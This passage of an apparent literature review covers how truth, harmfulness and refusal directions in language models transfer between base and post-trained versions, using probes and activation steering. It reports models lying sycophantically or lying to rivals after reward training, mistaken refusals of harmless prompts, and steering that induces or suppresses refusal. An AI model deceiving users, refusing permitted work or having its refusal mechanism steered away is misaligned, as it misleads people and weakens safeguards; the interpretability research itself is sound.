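A probe trained only on affirmative statements finds the sum t_G + t_P. Negated statements vary along t_G − t_P. The gap between the probe's scores for true and false negated statements is therefore

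2 (t_G + t_P)·(t_G − t_P) = 2 (|t_G|² − |t_P|²)

If the two directions have equal length, the gap is zero and the probe cannot separate true statements from false ones. If t_P is longer, the probe ranks false negated statements above true ones.

The lengths of t_G and t_P change from layer to layer. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (Poulis, Crovella and Terzi, 2026) measured how much of the truth-related variation each direction explains in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. At layer 7, t_P explained about 0.38 and t_G about 0.1. At layer 12 each explained about 0.33, and by layer 16 t_G explained more. Probes trained on affirmative statements behaved as the formula predicts. Their AUC on negated statements was close to 0 between layers 4 and 10, and they began to work on these statements in the middle layers. Poulis and colleagues conclude that the two-dimensional structure is a stage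 in the model's processing, which Bürger and colleagues observed because they happened to read layer 12 of a similar model.

Bürger and colleagues trained a classifier on all but one topic and tested it on the one left out. The classifier, which combines the general truth direction t_G with a separate estimate of polarity (whether a statement is affirmative or negated), was 93.9% accurate. Logistic regression trained on both affirmative and negated statements reached 94.6%, so the main gain came from including negated statements in training. Adding statements in German or joined by "and" or "or" revealed no important third direction. They found the same two-dimensional structure in the Llama 3 8B base model, so post-training is not needed to produce it.

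Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, suggest why pretraining would produce a truth direction. In ordinary text, true statements tend to appear alongside other true statements, and false ones alongside false ones, so a model that distinguishes the two kinds of text predicts later words better. They trained a one-layer model on artificial data with this property. The model first memorized individual facts and only much later linearly separated true statements from false ones. If this account is right, the truth direction should survive post-training for the same reason as the French-English direction, whether or not post-training makes special use of it.

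### Knowledge and truth directions after post-training

Du and colleagues tested whether this survives in Llama-3.1-8B by comparing the base model with Meta's Instruct model and an SFT model trained on the public Tulu 3 data. Each prompt gave two true and two false example statements with labels, then a test statement followed by "This statement is:". This four-shot format lets a base model do the task by continuing a pattern.

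Du and colleagues first located factual knowledge by patching between pairs of statements such as "The city of Seattle is in France" and "The city of Paris is in France". In every model, patching had the most effect at the subject, the object and the last token. Maps of the influential positions in the base and Instruct models correlated at 0.98 to nearly 1 across seven datasets, one of which used facts from the post-training data. However, the maps were coarse, because Du and colleagues set every value in the lower half of the range to zero and rounded the rest to tenths. Single positions still differed by up to 0.5 on a scale that ends at 1.

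Du and colleagues got more informative results by patching activations between models. Activations from the base model almost always worked in a post-trained model, while activations from a post-trained model often failed in the base model. The researchers infer that post-training keeps the base model's representations of facts usable and adds new ones.

They computed a truth direction for each model as the difference of means at layer 12. The three truth directions had high cosine similarity, unlike the models' refusal directions. They then trained mass-mean probes on five datasets and tested each model on a sixth, using either its own probe or the base model's. The table gives the probe results for the Instruct model and the steering results.

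| Test dataset | Instruct model's own probe (%) | Base model's probe (%) | Effect of own direction | Effect of base direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | 94.65 | 95.91 | 0.88 | 0.90 |
| Spanish translations | 95.18 | 98.94 | 0.84 | 0.81 |
| Inventors' countries | 88.73 | 92.18 | 0.71 | 0.72 |
| Animal classes | 98.75 | 96.46 | 0.79 | 0.83 |
| Element symbols | 96.18 | 95.13 | 0.73 | 0.77 |
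| Scientific facts | 82.47 | 80.86 | 0.62 | 0.66 |

On the Instruct model, the base model's probe did better than the model's own probe on three datasets and worse on the other three. On the SFT model, it was between 0.4 points worse and 2.2 points better than the model's own. The base model's probe can do better because neither probe saw the test topic in training, and a difference of means is not the most accurate classifier even on familiar topics.

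Like the harmfulness accuracies of Wang and colleagues, these figures depend on a fixed threshold. On the cities dataset, the base model's probe scored 81.06% on the base model and 95.91% on the Instruct model, and part of that difference may come from the threshold. Bürger and colleagues' classifier misclassified about 200 city statements, all of them false, because of its threshold, although the direction separated true from false statements perfectly.

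The last two columns give the intervention effect. Let D be the average of P(TRUE) − P(FALSE) over a set of statements before steering, and D′ the same average afterwards. Then

- for false statements steered toward TRUE, effect = (D′ − D) / (1 − D)
- for true statements steered toward FALSE, effect = (D′ − D) / (−1 − D)

The effect is the change in D that steering causes, divided by the change needed to reach complete confidence in the opposite answer. If a model starts at D = −0.8 on false statements and steering moves it to 0.82, the effect is 1.62/1.8 = 0.90. Marks and Tegmark instead divided by the gap between the model's answers to true and false statements, so their numbers are not comparable with these.

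On the cities dataset, the base model's direction had an effect of 0.90 on the Instruct model, compared with 0.88 for the Instruct model's own direction. The base model's direction matched or beat the Instruct model's on five of the six datasets. On the SFT model, the effects of the base model's direction and the SFT model's own direction differed by at most 0.02. A direction found without any post-trained activations therefore affects later computation in both post-trained models.

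The Mistral results are similar, but they cover only one post-trained model, Mistral-7B-Instruct. On the cities dataset, the base model's probe was 95.82% accurate on that model, against 95.90% for the native probe. The intervention effects were 0.69 for the base model's direction and 0.67 for the native one, and the base model's direction had at least as large an effect on every dataset. Du and colleagues dropped the Mistral SFT model because it did no better than random guessing on these statements.

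The transfer results in both families show only a limited amount because all six datasets consist of affirmative statements. At layer 12 of the same Llama Instruct model, Poulis and colleagues found t_G and t_P about equally strong, so the direction that Du and colleagues moved between models is probably a mixture of the two. It would work as well if it tracked how closely a city and a country are associated, or how plausible the sentence is, since a base model needs both kinds of information to predict text. Training and testing on negated statements as well would have separated these possibilities.

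### Truth or the coming answer

A more serious doubt is that the difference of means may capture the coming answer instead of truth. According to the main text of their paper, Du and colleagues computed the direction at the last token of the four-shot prompt, just before the model outputs TRUE or FALSE. At that point, a true statement is also one that calls for the answer TRUE. Both the base model and the post-trained model have to prepare one of these two words. A shared direction for the words would transfer between the models and change their answers under steering, even if the models represented truth quite differently.

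According to the appendix, Du and colleagues instead found the direction using bare statements without examples, and read the activation at the last token of the statement. The paper does not resolve this contradiction, but the appendix is probably correct, because it is more specific and matches the procedure of Marks and Tegmark. If so, the researchers recorded the activation before any question appeared, and the steering result is more impressive, because a change at the end of the statement alters an answer several tokens later.

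An experiment can separate truth from the model's answer by varying which label stands for "true". Half of the prompts could use examples that label true statements FALSE and false statements TRUE, or each prompt could assign random letters to the two answers. When the labels are swapped, a probe that tracks truth would still rank statements by truth, while a probe that tracks the answer would reverse its ranking. In steering, adding a truth direction should push the model toward whichever label the prompt assigns to true statements, and adding an answer direction should push it toward the same label every time.

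Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, ran a control of this kind for probes. In a simple game, the prompt states a secret bit, and the model should report it truthfully to an ally and falsely to a rival, using letters that change on every trial. The true bit and the prescribed answer always match on ally trials, so training labels from those trials don't determine which one a probe learns to track. On rival trials the two are always opposite, so any fixed probe's AUC for truth and its AUC for the prescribed answer must add up to 1.

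Gemma-2-9B learned through rewards to lie to rivals every time. A probe trained on its ally trials had an AUC for truth of 0.006 on rival trials at the final layer, so it followed the model's answer almost perfectly. A probe trained on both kinds of trial had an AUC of 1.000, so the true bit was still in the activations. In two other models, which gave rivals the same answer whatever the bit was, probes trained on ally trials still had AUCs for truth of 0.815 and 0.969.

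The game's prompt states the bit, so the probe may read a copy of the input, whereas a statement about Paris in the truth datasets requires the model to recall a fact. Jayabahu also fitted and tested each probe on activations from the same model, so the game does not show whether a base model's truth probe follows the answer after transfer to another model.

Poulis and colleagues came closer to the original setting, although they used only instruction-tuned models. They compared directions from bare statements with directions from prompts that asked "Is the following correct?" and ended in "Answer:". For simple facts and their negations, the two directions were almost perpendicular at some layers. Replacing the final colon with a full stop changed little, but dropping the word "Answer" made the directions align. Much of the difference therefore comes from the cue to answer, not from which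 token is last.

The result does not show that the second direction encodes the answer itself. Prompts that asked for TRUE or FALSE gave directions similar to those from prompts that asked for yes or no, which is evidence against the direction encoding one particular word, but it could still encode agreement. The cue may also lead the model to judge the statement more thoroughly. The experiment could not separate these explanations because a true statement always called for an affirmative answer. An unrelated opening sentence followed by "Answer:" also changed the direction, though by less.

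Two other studies give partial, conflicting evidence. In *Not One Belief* (2026), a fixed truth probe's score changes with the answer that Qwen2.5-7B keeps during a dialogue, as the objection would predict. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) trains a probe on a base model's activations for plain statements and applies it to fine-tuned models under chat templates. The probe separates true from false statements nearly as well as probes trained under those templates, and only the threshold shifts. No question follows a plain statement, so the probe could not have learned to detect an upcoming answer. The study warns, however, that the probe may track coherence or likelihood instead of belief.

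Du and colleagues' result still lacks a decisive control, which is to transfer the direction from a base model to the post-trained model and test it on prompts where a true statement requires the answer FALSE.

### Judging a statement and answering honestly

Even a direction that tracks truth perfectly might have little to do with honesty. Judging whether "The city of Paris is in France" is true requires recalling a fact. Answering honestly requires the model to give the answer its own computation supports, even when a user or an instruction favors a different one. Laubrock found base models that represent the truth of negated statements but still answer wrongly, so a wrong answer from a model that represents the truth isn't necessarily dishonest.

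Some evidence seems to connect lying with how models represent false statements. Bürger and colleagues had Llama-3-8B-Instruct play roles such as a real estate agent who needs to sell a house with termites. Their classifier, trained only on simple statements, distinguished 49 clear lies from 55 truthful replies with 93.8% accuracy. But it read the activation at the end of each finished reply, so it could succeed by judging the reply as a false statement, without detecting anything about how the model came to lie.

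In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) asked models science and mathematics questions, then asked again with a note from a supposed expert who favored a particular answer. They counted a model as lying sycophantically if it switched its answer to agree. Probes trained on ordinary truths reached an AUC of 0.74 on these lies in both the 70- and 8-billion-parameter Llama base models, but only 0.62 and 0.59 in the corresponding chat models. Probes trained on sycophantic lies and on ordinary truths also pointed in more similar directions in the base models than in the chat models.

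Post-training thus appears to have moved this kind of lying away from the truth direction, while Du and colleagues found that the direction for simple statements barely changed. Ying and colleagues suggest that this shift may help explain why chat models are more sycophantic, but they did not test whether it causes sycophancy, and the transfer was weak even in the base models. A probe trained on all kinds of truth and lying together did well on all of them, so the chat model still had a general direction. Yet steering along that direction slightly lowered the model's confidence in correct answers relative to incorrect ones, while steering along directions specific to one kind of truth raised it.

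None of these studies shows that honesty training relies on the base model's truth direction. Showing this would require training a model to be honest, disrupting the direction, and checking whether the model gives fewer honest answers under pressure, even on questions it can still answer correctly. Steering a model from TRUE to FALSE on a statement about a city tests only whether it uses the direction to label statements when prompted to.

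## Refusal directions moved between base and post-trained models

Harmfulness and truth are properties of a text, so representing them can help a model predict text. Refusal is something a model does, so it is less obvious that a base model should have a direction for it. Arditi and colleagues found that the chat model's refusal direction is already active in base models, and Kissane and colleagues used it to make base models refuse. Du and colleagues, using some of the same models, found that a base model's own refusal direction usually fails in the post-trained model. Each group measured something different, so their findings conflict less than their conclusions.

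### The chat model's direction in base activations

Arditi and colleagues tested their idea of repurposing in an appendix, on four pairs of chat and base models. They took the refusal direction from each chat model, ran 128 harmful and harmless instructions through both models of the pair, and computed the cosine similarity between the direction and the activations. In the base models, much as in the chat models, the similarity was high on harmful instructions and low on harmless ones, which is why they favored repurposing.

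This test measures how strongly a direction from one model shows up in the activations of another, not whether the direction has any effect there. Arditi and colleagues did not steer the base models, and they assumed that base models do not refuse harmful requests.

Strong expression also does not mean that the two models' own directions match. Let d be the base model's difference of means between harmful and harmless instructions at the position where the activations come from, and r the chat model's refusal direction. The average gap between the two groups of activations along r is

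d·r / |r| = |d| cos(d, r)

The gap can be clear even when the cosine is small, if d is long compared with the spread of the activations along r. If d has length 10 and a cosine of 0.15 with r, harmful and harmless activations lie 1.5 apart along r. If each group has a spread of 0.5 along r, the gap is three times the spread, and a probe that uses only r reaches an AUC of about 0.98, even though d and r are 81° apart. The numbers are invented, but they show that the appendix would be compatible with a low cosine between the two models' refusal directions, which Du and colleagues later reported.

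The position where activations are read also matters. Arditi and colleagues put a newline after each instruction and read the activations there. The chat models received the part of their template that precedes the instruction, and the base models received no template. The activations therefore come from just after the request, before any text that opens the assistant's reply.

### Base models that refuse

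Kissane and colleagues tested whether base models refuse harmful requests. They gave 100 such requests from JailbreakBench to three base models (Qwen 1.5 0.5B, Gemma 2 9B and LLaMA 1 7B) and to a chat model built from each (Vicuna 7B for LLaMA 1). Each prompt marked the user's turn and the start of an assistant's reply. They counted a reply as a refusal if it began with a stock phrase such as "I cannot" or "As an AI". On average, the base models refused 48% of the requests and the chat models 90%.

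A base model given such a prompt predicts what an assistant would say next, and a refusal is a likely reply to a harmful request. The model can therefore refuse without being trained to. How often it refuses depends on the prompt, and Kissane and colleagues give the exact rates little weight because small edits to the prompt can change a base model's output considerably. They also left out Vicuna's system prompt, the general instructions that precede a conversation, so that it could not influence the LLaMA 1 base model's responses.

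They then steered the base models with two vectors, one computed in the base model and one in the chat model. Each was a difference of means from 32 pairs of harmful and harmless instructions. They added each vector to the base model's activations at every token position, at the layer it came from, with an adjustable strength. With steering, the base models refused more than 88% of the harmful requests, but they also began to refuse harmless instructions from Alpaca. The replies differed slightly depending on which model the vector came from.

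Kissane and colleagues test backward transfer causally. They show that the later layers of a base model can turn a vector from the chat model into a refusal, which Arditi and colleagues could not establish in their appendix. They infer that chat training in the Qwen and Gemma families strengthens a refusal mechanism that pretraining had already produced.

LLaMA 1, whose web data predates ChatGPT and its transcripts, gave a less clean result. It refused about half of the harmful requests, but in short, blunt statements, whereas Vicuna gave long moralizing explanations. Steering still induced refusals, but with the base model's own direction, many were what Kissane and colleagues call "incompetent refusals", in which the model claims that it does not understand the request or cannot fulfill it. They suggest that chat training may have changed the mechanism more in this model family. But LLaMA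 1 is also a weaker model that sometimes just repeats the instruction, so it is hard to tell whether the result is due to its older data or its weaker ability.

Counting phrases does not distinguish incompetent refusals, which admit ignorance, from moral objections, because both can begin with "I cannot". Du and colleagues used a similar list that includes "I don't" and "I am not", so a base model that begins with "I don't know how" would count as refusing. Some of the refusals that steering produces in base models may be admissions of ignorance.

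According to Du and colleagues, Panickssery and colleagues (2024) found that the base and chat versions of Llama 2 have similar steering vectors for answering multiple-choice questions. Kissane and colleagues add that this earlier study also examined the transfer of refusal vectors from the base model to the chat model. A base model can answer multiple-choice questions by continuing a pattern, so similar vectors for that task do not show whether the two models use the same direction to begin a free-form reply with a refusal.

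### The base model's direction in post-trained models

Du and colleagues tested forward transfer, which Kissane and colleagues had not tried when inducing refusals. They found each model's vector with Arditi and colleagues' procedure, using harmful prompts from AdvBench and harmless ones from Alpaca. To induce refusal, they added the vector at its full length, at the layer it came from and at every token position, and counted refusals on 100 harmless prompts.

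In the Llama-3.1-8B family, the base model's refusal direction had a very low cosine similarity with those of the SFT and Instruct models. Steering with the base model's direction still made the SFT model refuse 85% of the harmless prompts, compared with 100% for the SFT model's own direction. The Instruct model refused only 8% with the base model's direction and 100% with its own. The base model refused 59% when steered with its own direction, up from 1% without steering.

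Du and colleagues conclude that post-training changes the refusal direction and that forward transfer is limited. The 85% result fits this poorly, since the base model's direction worked better in the SFT model than in the base model itself. They treat this case as abnormal and suggest that the SFT model is more prone to refuse in general, and that the DPO stage in the Instruct model's training may have reduced this tendency.

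Their comparison cannot test the suggestion about DPO, because the SFT model is not an earlier stage of the Instruct model. The two models were post-trained separately from the same base model, and they differ in their data and in every stage of training. In *Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026), a refusal vector from an SFT checkpoint keeps its effect after most later training methods, including ordinary DPO.

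The SFT and Instruct models were post-trained separately from the same base model, yet the SFT model's refusal direction made the Instruct model refuse 98% of harmless prompts. The two runs had therefore produced nearly interchangeable refusal directions. Both directions may have inherited a common structure from the base model, even though the base model's difference of means did not recover it. Or both runs may have built the direction anew from similar examples of refusals, in which case the agreement would be little evidence about pretraining.

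The other two families, both of which Kissane and colleagues had used, show the same pattern as the Instruct result. In the Qwen 1.5 chat model, the base model's direction raised refusals of harmless prompts from 3% to 27%, while the chat model's own direction raised them to 68%. In Gemma 2, the base model's direction raised them from 2% to 9%, and the post-trained model's own direction raised them to 75%. Experiments that suppress refusal give broadly similar results, in that a direction from a post-trained model's own activations usually works and one from its base model is much less reliable.

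The table lists the main results. "Own" is the rate with the target model's own direction.

| Study | Source of the direction | Target model | Measurement | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arditi and colleagues | Four chat models | Their base models | Cosine similarity of activations with the direction | High on harmful prompts, low on harmless ones |
| Kissane and colleagues | Base and chat models | Base models | Harmful requests refused after steering | More than 88% |
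| Kissane and colleagues | LLaMA 1 base | LLaMA 1 base | Kind of refusal after steering | Often "incompetent" |
| Panickssery and colleagues | Llama 2 base and chat | No transfer | Similarity of vectors for multiple-choice answers | Similar |
| Du and colleagues | Llama 3.1 base | Llama 3.1 SFT | Harmless prompts refused after steering | 85% (own: 100%) |
| Du and colleagues | Llama 3.1 base | Llama 3.1 Instruct | Harmless prompts refused after steering | 8% (own: 100%) |
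| Du and colleagues | Llama 3.1 SFT | Llama 3.1 Instruct | Harmless prompts refused after steering | 98% (own: 100%) |
| Du and colleagues | Qwen 1.5 base | Qwen 1.5 chat | Harmless prompts refused after steering | 27% (own: 68%) |
| Du and colleagues | Gemma 2 base | Gemma 2 chat | Harmless prompts refused after steering | 9% (own: 75%) |

### Harmfulness and refusal at different tokens

All of these studies find their direction by comparing harmful prompts with harmless ones. In a chat model that refuses nearly every harmful prompt, this comparison mixes harmfulness with refusal, because the harmful prompts are also the ones the model is about to refuse. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) separated the two in the post-trained models Llama 2 Chat 7B, Llama 3 Instruct 8B and Qwen2 Instruct 7B.

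They first removed the template tokens between the request and the reply. Refusals of harmful instructions from AdvBench fell from 100% to 85.3% in Llama 2, from 96% to 58.9% in Llama 3 and from 98% to 81.3% in Qwen2. The requests were the same with and without these tokens, so part of the decision to refuse seems to form at the template tokens.

They then compared activations at two positions, the last token of the instruction and the last token of the template. The useful cases were the models' mistakes, namely harmful instructions that a model accepted and harmless ones that it refused. For each of these they computed

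s(h) = cos(h, mean of refused harmful instructions) − cos(h, mean of accepted harmless instructions)

A positive score means the activation is closer to those of harmful instructions that the model correctly refused. At the end of the instruction, activations grouped by harmfulness. Harmful requests that the model accepted mostly scored positive, and harmless requests that it refused mostly scored negative. At the last template token, the pattern reversed, and activations grouped by whether the model refused.

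Zhao and colleagues extracted a harmfulness direction from the end of the instruction and a refusal direction from the end of the template. The two directions had a low cosine similarity, about 0.1 on average in Llama 2. Both could induce refusals. In Llama 3, the harmfulness direction made the model refuse up to 94% of harmless instructions, and the refusal direction made it refuse up to 100%. The harmfulness direction was much less effective in the other two models.

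Steering along either direction can cause a refusal, so refusal rates cannot show that the two directions represent different things. The researchers therefore added a question to each instruction, asking whether the prompt could cause harm, and told the model to answer "Certainly" if it could and "No" otherwise, so that the answer for a harmless request sounded like a refusal. Steering along the harmfulness direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", so the model now judged the request harmful, while steering along the refusal direction generally left the answer at "No".

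*Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026) reports a similar separation between harm and refusal in a multilingual model. The harm direction has a cosine of at most 0.10 with the change in activations that accompanies refusal at every layer. The harm signal is also weak. It separates harmful from harmless prompts by at most 0.95 standard deviations, which would correspond to an AUC of about 0.75 if the scores were normally distributed. It peaks in the middle of the network, whereas the change that accompanies refusal grows steadily into the late layers.

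Zhao and colleagues tested only post-trained models, but their result suggests what to expect from a base model. If a researcher gives a base model a bare request, no template tokens follow it, so the natural place to read activations is the last token of the request. A difference of means there can yield a harmfulness direction. There is no particular reason to expect a refusal direction, because nothing in the text shows that an assistant is about to answer, so the model is not preparing a reply.

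A dialogue prompt such as "User: … Assistant:" partly supplies the missing position, because at the final colon the model has to predict the first word of an assistant's reply. If it predicts a refusal, its activations must contain something that makes "I cannot" likely. Kissane and colleagues and Du and colleagues both used prompts of this kind. Arditi and colleagues did not, and they took base-model activations from the position where Zhao and colleagues later found harmfulness represented. The appendix by Arditi and colleagues is therefore better evidence that base models' representation of harmful requests overlaps with the refusal direction than that base models represent refusal.

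### How far the results conflict

Kissane and colleagues induced refusals in base models using vectors from post-trained models, and Du and colleagues did the reverse, so their seemingly conflicting results on the same Qwen and Gemma models come from different tests. Du and colleagues describe refusal directions as transferring backward (from post-trained to base models) but not forward. Their evidence for backward transfer comes from Kissane and colleagues' work, since their own steering tables contain only forward transfer.

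For a model to refuse a harmful request, the request has to activate some internal trigger, and later layers have to turn that trigger into a refusal. Backward transfer puts the chat model's trigger into the base model to test whether the base model's later layers can produce a refusal. Forward transfer takes whatever vector harmful requests activate in the base model and tests whether the post-trained model's later layers respond to it. If a base model's later layers can produce refusals but harmful requests only weakly activate the trigger, the model would pass the backward test and fail the forward one.

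The base model's refusal rate should then matter, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose that the activation just before the reply has a component of size R along the trigger direction whenever a model is about to refuse, and none otherwise. The difference of means then has a component along that direction equal to R times the difference between the refusal rates on harmful and harmless prompts. For Llama 3.1, Du and colleagues report that the Instruct model refuses 98% of harmful prompts and 0% of harmless ones, while the base model refuses 21% and 1%. This component is therefore 0.98R for the Instruct model and 0.20R for the base model. Adding the base model's vector would push the Instruct model only about a fifth as far toward refusal as adding its own, which may be too little to change any reply.

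This cannot be the whole explanation. The base models in Kissane and colleagues' experiment refused 48% of harmful requests on average, and LLaMA 1 refused about half, so the Qwen and Gemma base models must also have averaged about half. Their vectors should then contain about half the push toward refusal. The base model's direction produced 40% as many refusals as the chat model's own in Qwen, which is roughly in line, but only 12% as many in Gemma.

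The strength of steering may account for some of the remainder. Kissane and colleagues adjusted the strength, while Du and colleagues always added the vector at its original length. A base model's vector may be shorter, or may point mostly elsewhere, and then it needs a larger multiple to have the same effect. But if the base model's vector is as long as the chat model's and has a cosine of 0.15 with it, matching the chat vector's push along the refusal direction takes 6.7 times the base vector. Almost all of that addition would be perpendicular to the refusal direction and would probably disrupt the text before the model refused. Du and colleagues' result shows that the base model's vector is a poor substitute at its original length, but it doesn't rule out every vector from the base model.

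The extraction position may also explain the base model vector's low cosine with the other two. Du and colleagues' selection procedure chose the fourth token from the end for the Llama 3.1 base model, the second from the end for the SFT model and the last for the Instruct model. The base model's prompt has only a line break, "Assistant" and a colon after the request, so its vector probably comes from the end of the request. By Zhao and colleagues' account, it would then be a harmfulness direction. That would explain the low cosine, and also how the vector could still make the SFT model refuse, since a harmfulness direction can induce refusals.

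But the same account makes the 8% in the Instruct model harder to explain. In *HARC*, Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured the cosine between the harmfulness and refusal directions at each layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. It was highest around layer 12 and fell sharply between layers 20 and 28. Du and colleagues took all three Llama vectors from layer 11, near the peak. If the base model's vector were a harmfulness direction that survived post-training, it should have overlapped with the Instruct model's refusal direction at that layer and caused more refusals than it did. The base model's vector may instead have captured other differences between AdvBench and Alpaca, such as style, which post-training need not preserve.

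Token position also cannot explain the Qwen and Gemma results, because Du and colleagues took the vectors for both models in each pair from the last token. The inputs still differed, though. The Gemma base prompt ended in "assistant:", while the chat template uses the word "model" and no colon.

*Attention Sees, MLP Refuses* (2026) compares pairs of base and instruct models and separates the contributions of attention from those of the multilayer perceptron (MLP), the part of each layer that processes every position on its own. Probes for harmfulness did not become systematically more accurate after post-training, but the MLPs added more to the activations in favor of refusal. The median share of this contribution that came from the last quarter of the network rose from 23% to 64%. The MLPs' total contribution still grew in all six tested pairs when both models received the same input and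 their activations were read at the same position, so a difference in templates cannot explain the increase.

This fits the idea that base models recognize harmful requests but connect them only weakly to refusal. Whether post-training strengthens an existing connection or builds a new one depends partly on how weak a connection can be and still count as existing. Kissane and colleagues describe the change as strengthening. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) says post-training builds the mechanism that triggers refusal from scratch. The mechanism's closest precursor has a cosine of 0.155 with the final direction, which is twice the value expected by chance but accounts for only 2.4% of the direction's squared length. By contrast, the model's representation of moral content forms in pretraining and rotates by about 40° (a cosine of 0.77) in post-training.

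These results leave only the contrast between the SFT and Instruct models unexplained. The same vector caused refusals on 85% of prompts in the SFT model and 8% in the Instruct model, although the two models' own refusal directions are nearly interchangeable. Perhaps many kinds of disturbance make the SFT model refuse. Adding a random vector of the same length would test this, but Du and colleagues report no such control. If random vectors also made the SFT model refuse most harmless prompts, the 85% would not be evidence of inherited structure.

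### More than one refusal direction

The comparisons so far assume that each model has one refusal direction. Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) tested this assumption in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, using three post-trained models, Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen 7B. They computed a separate direction for each of 11 sets of prompts that call for different kinds of non-compliance. Some sets contained unsafe requests. Others contained requests that the model could not fulfill, that lacked necessary information, or that only looked unsafe and were refused by mistake.

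In Gemma, the 11 directions typically had cosine similarities between 0.4 and 0.6, and some pairs were close to perpendicular. Directions for safety refusals were more similar to one another than to directions for refusing requests that were beyond the model's abilities or missing information. But steering along any of the 11 had nearly the same effect. As the steering strength increased, the model refused more of both the harmful and the harmless requests. The choice of direction mainly affected how the model refused, for example whether it cited a policy or asked for clarification.

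Nearly perpendicular directions in one model can all induce refusal, which weakens two inferences from the transfer experiments. A low cosine between a base model's direction and a chat model's does not show that the base model's direction will fail in the chat model. And if a chat model's vector makes a base model refuse, the two models need not use the same direction, since the vector may be only one of many that induce refusal. The forward failures, in which a base model's direction does not make a chat model refuse, remain informative. If many directions can make the chat model refuse, a low cosine with the chat model's own direction does not explain these failures, though insufficient strength might.

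The different kinds of refusal may also help to explain the LLaMA 1 results. The model's "incompetent refusals" resemble the replies that Joad and colleagues elicited with requests beyond a model's abilities, which had their own directions. The LLaMA 1 base model could therefore have a working direction for saying that it cannot do something, while Vicuna learned one for refusing on moral grounds. Kissane and colleagues raised the possibility of a separate direction for incompetent refusals but did not test it. A comparison that sorted the replies by kind could find that directions transfer for one kind of refusal but not the other.

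Joad and colleagues used sparse autoencoders to look for what the different refusal directions have in common. They found a core of features that are active across kinds of refusal, and a larger number specific to particular styles or domains. A difference of means combines both sets into one vector, in proportions that depend on the prompts. If a base model has some of the core features but few of the safety-specific ones, its vector could have low cosine similarity with the chat model's even though the models share part of the mechanism.

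Two other studies of post-trained models suggest that a handful of directions is also too few. *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models* (2026) finds that, in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, subspaces spanned by five steering directions do not capture refusals with causes other than safety training. *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (2026) compares refusals of harmful requests with mistaken refusals of harmless ones. The mistaken refusals need substantially more dimensions to account for 80% of the variation in their activations, and their direction is less aligned with the general refusal direction.

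A base model's refusals could also be spread across several directions, but these studies examined only post-trained models. Transferring a single vector from the base model to the post-trained model would miss such a mechanism even if post-training had kept all of it. To test for it, researchers would have to extract several directions from a base model, separate safety refusals from admissions of inability, and steer the post-trained model with each direction at matched strength.

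## How pretraining data changes what a base model holds

Kissane and colleagues found that the Qwen 1.5 and Gemma 2 base models refuse harmful requests, and inferred that pretraining had already produced a refusal mechanism. Readers of their post objected that neither model had learned from raw web text alone. If developers mix assistant dialogues into the pretraining data, a base model can learn to refuse from examples, much as it would in supervised fine-tuning. A refusal direction in such a model would be weak evidence of what models learn from ordinary text.

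### What developers disclose

The developers' reports support the objection. According to the *Qwen2 Technical Report* (2024), Alibaba's Qwen team used earlier Qwen models to filter out low-quality text and to write synthetic pretraining data. The team also added "high-quality multi-task instruction data", as it had for previous Qwen models. Kissane and colleagues used Qwen 1.5. The team has not described that model's pretraining data in comparable detail, but the reference to previous models suggests that it was trained on instruction data too.

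Google's report on Gemma 2 describes a different intervention, "considerable safety filtering" of the pretraining data, meant to make both the base model and its fine-tuned versions less likely to produce harmful content. Both model families came after ChatGPT's release in November 2022, so even the web pages in their data may have included copied chatbot replies.

Pretraining data for newer models has moved further from raw text. The *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (2024) describes using Qwen2-Instruct models to score and filter data, and Qwen2-72B-Instruct to generate synthetic text, mainly in mathematics, code and general knowledge. *Hunyuan-Large* (2024) explains that Tencent filtered for toxicity and used specialized models to write instructions and answers for pretraining. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the company Reflection, describes a model pretrained on 23.8 trillion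 tokens, only 35% of them English web text. Reflection removed harmful content before pretraining and added two stages of midtraining before post-training.

These disclosures affect studies already described, including Tsatsos's transfer experiments. Two of the four base models in those experiments, Qwen2.5-14B and Qwen2.5-32B, were trained partly on text written by a post-trained assistant, and a third, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, belongs to the same family. The base models could therefore have learned from examples of refusal, but the disclosures do not show that they did. The Qwen2.5 report does not mention refusals in the synthetic data, and text about mathematics and code may contain few.

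Documented data can still be filtered. *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (2026) lists the filters used on two public collections of web text. C4's creators used a list of sexual vocabulary, and Dolma's used a classifier trained on comments labeled for toxicity. Because the filters are documented, researchers can at least check what they removed.

### Two ways to produce a refusing base model

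Assistant dialogues and safety filtering could each make a base model refuse more often. Dialogues add examples of refusal, while filtering can raise the share of refusals among the replies that remain. Suppose a corpus contains 100 harmful requests with replies, of which 80 comply and 20 refuse. A filter that detects harmful content will mostly catch the replies that comply. If it removes 60 of those and none of the refusals, the share of refusals rises from 20% to 50% (20 of the remaining 40 replies). A model that accurately predicts the filtered text would refuse more often.

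The objection weakens some claims about base models more than others. If Qwen 1.5 learned a refusal direction from instruction data, post-training may still have reused that direction, and the steering results of Kissane and colleagues would still hold. But the further claim that predicting ordinary text produces a refusal mechanism would fail. The objection applies less to harmfulness probes, because telling a recipe from a threat helps a model predict any large body of text.

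One participant in the discussion of the post argued that a model trained on filtered text and added instruction data is still a base model, because it is still trained to predict the next word. The reply was that the dispute is about which text it learns to predict. Both positions are reasonable, depending on the question. A study of how post-training changes a particular model can start from whatever the developer calls its base, but finding out where refusal comes from requires knowing what data the base model was trained on.

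### Models with older data

Models trained before ChatGPT offer a partial test. LLaMA 1 7B refused about half of the harmful requests. Kissane and colleagues also cite earlier work in which the Llama 2 7B base model, whose pretraining data ends in September 2022, refuses harmful requests.

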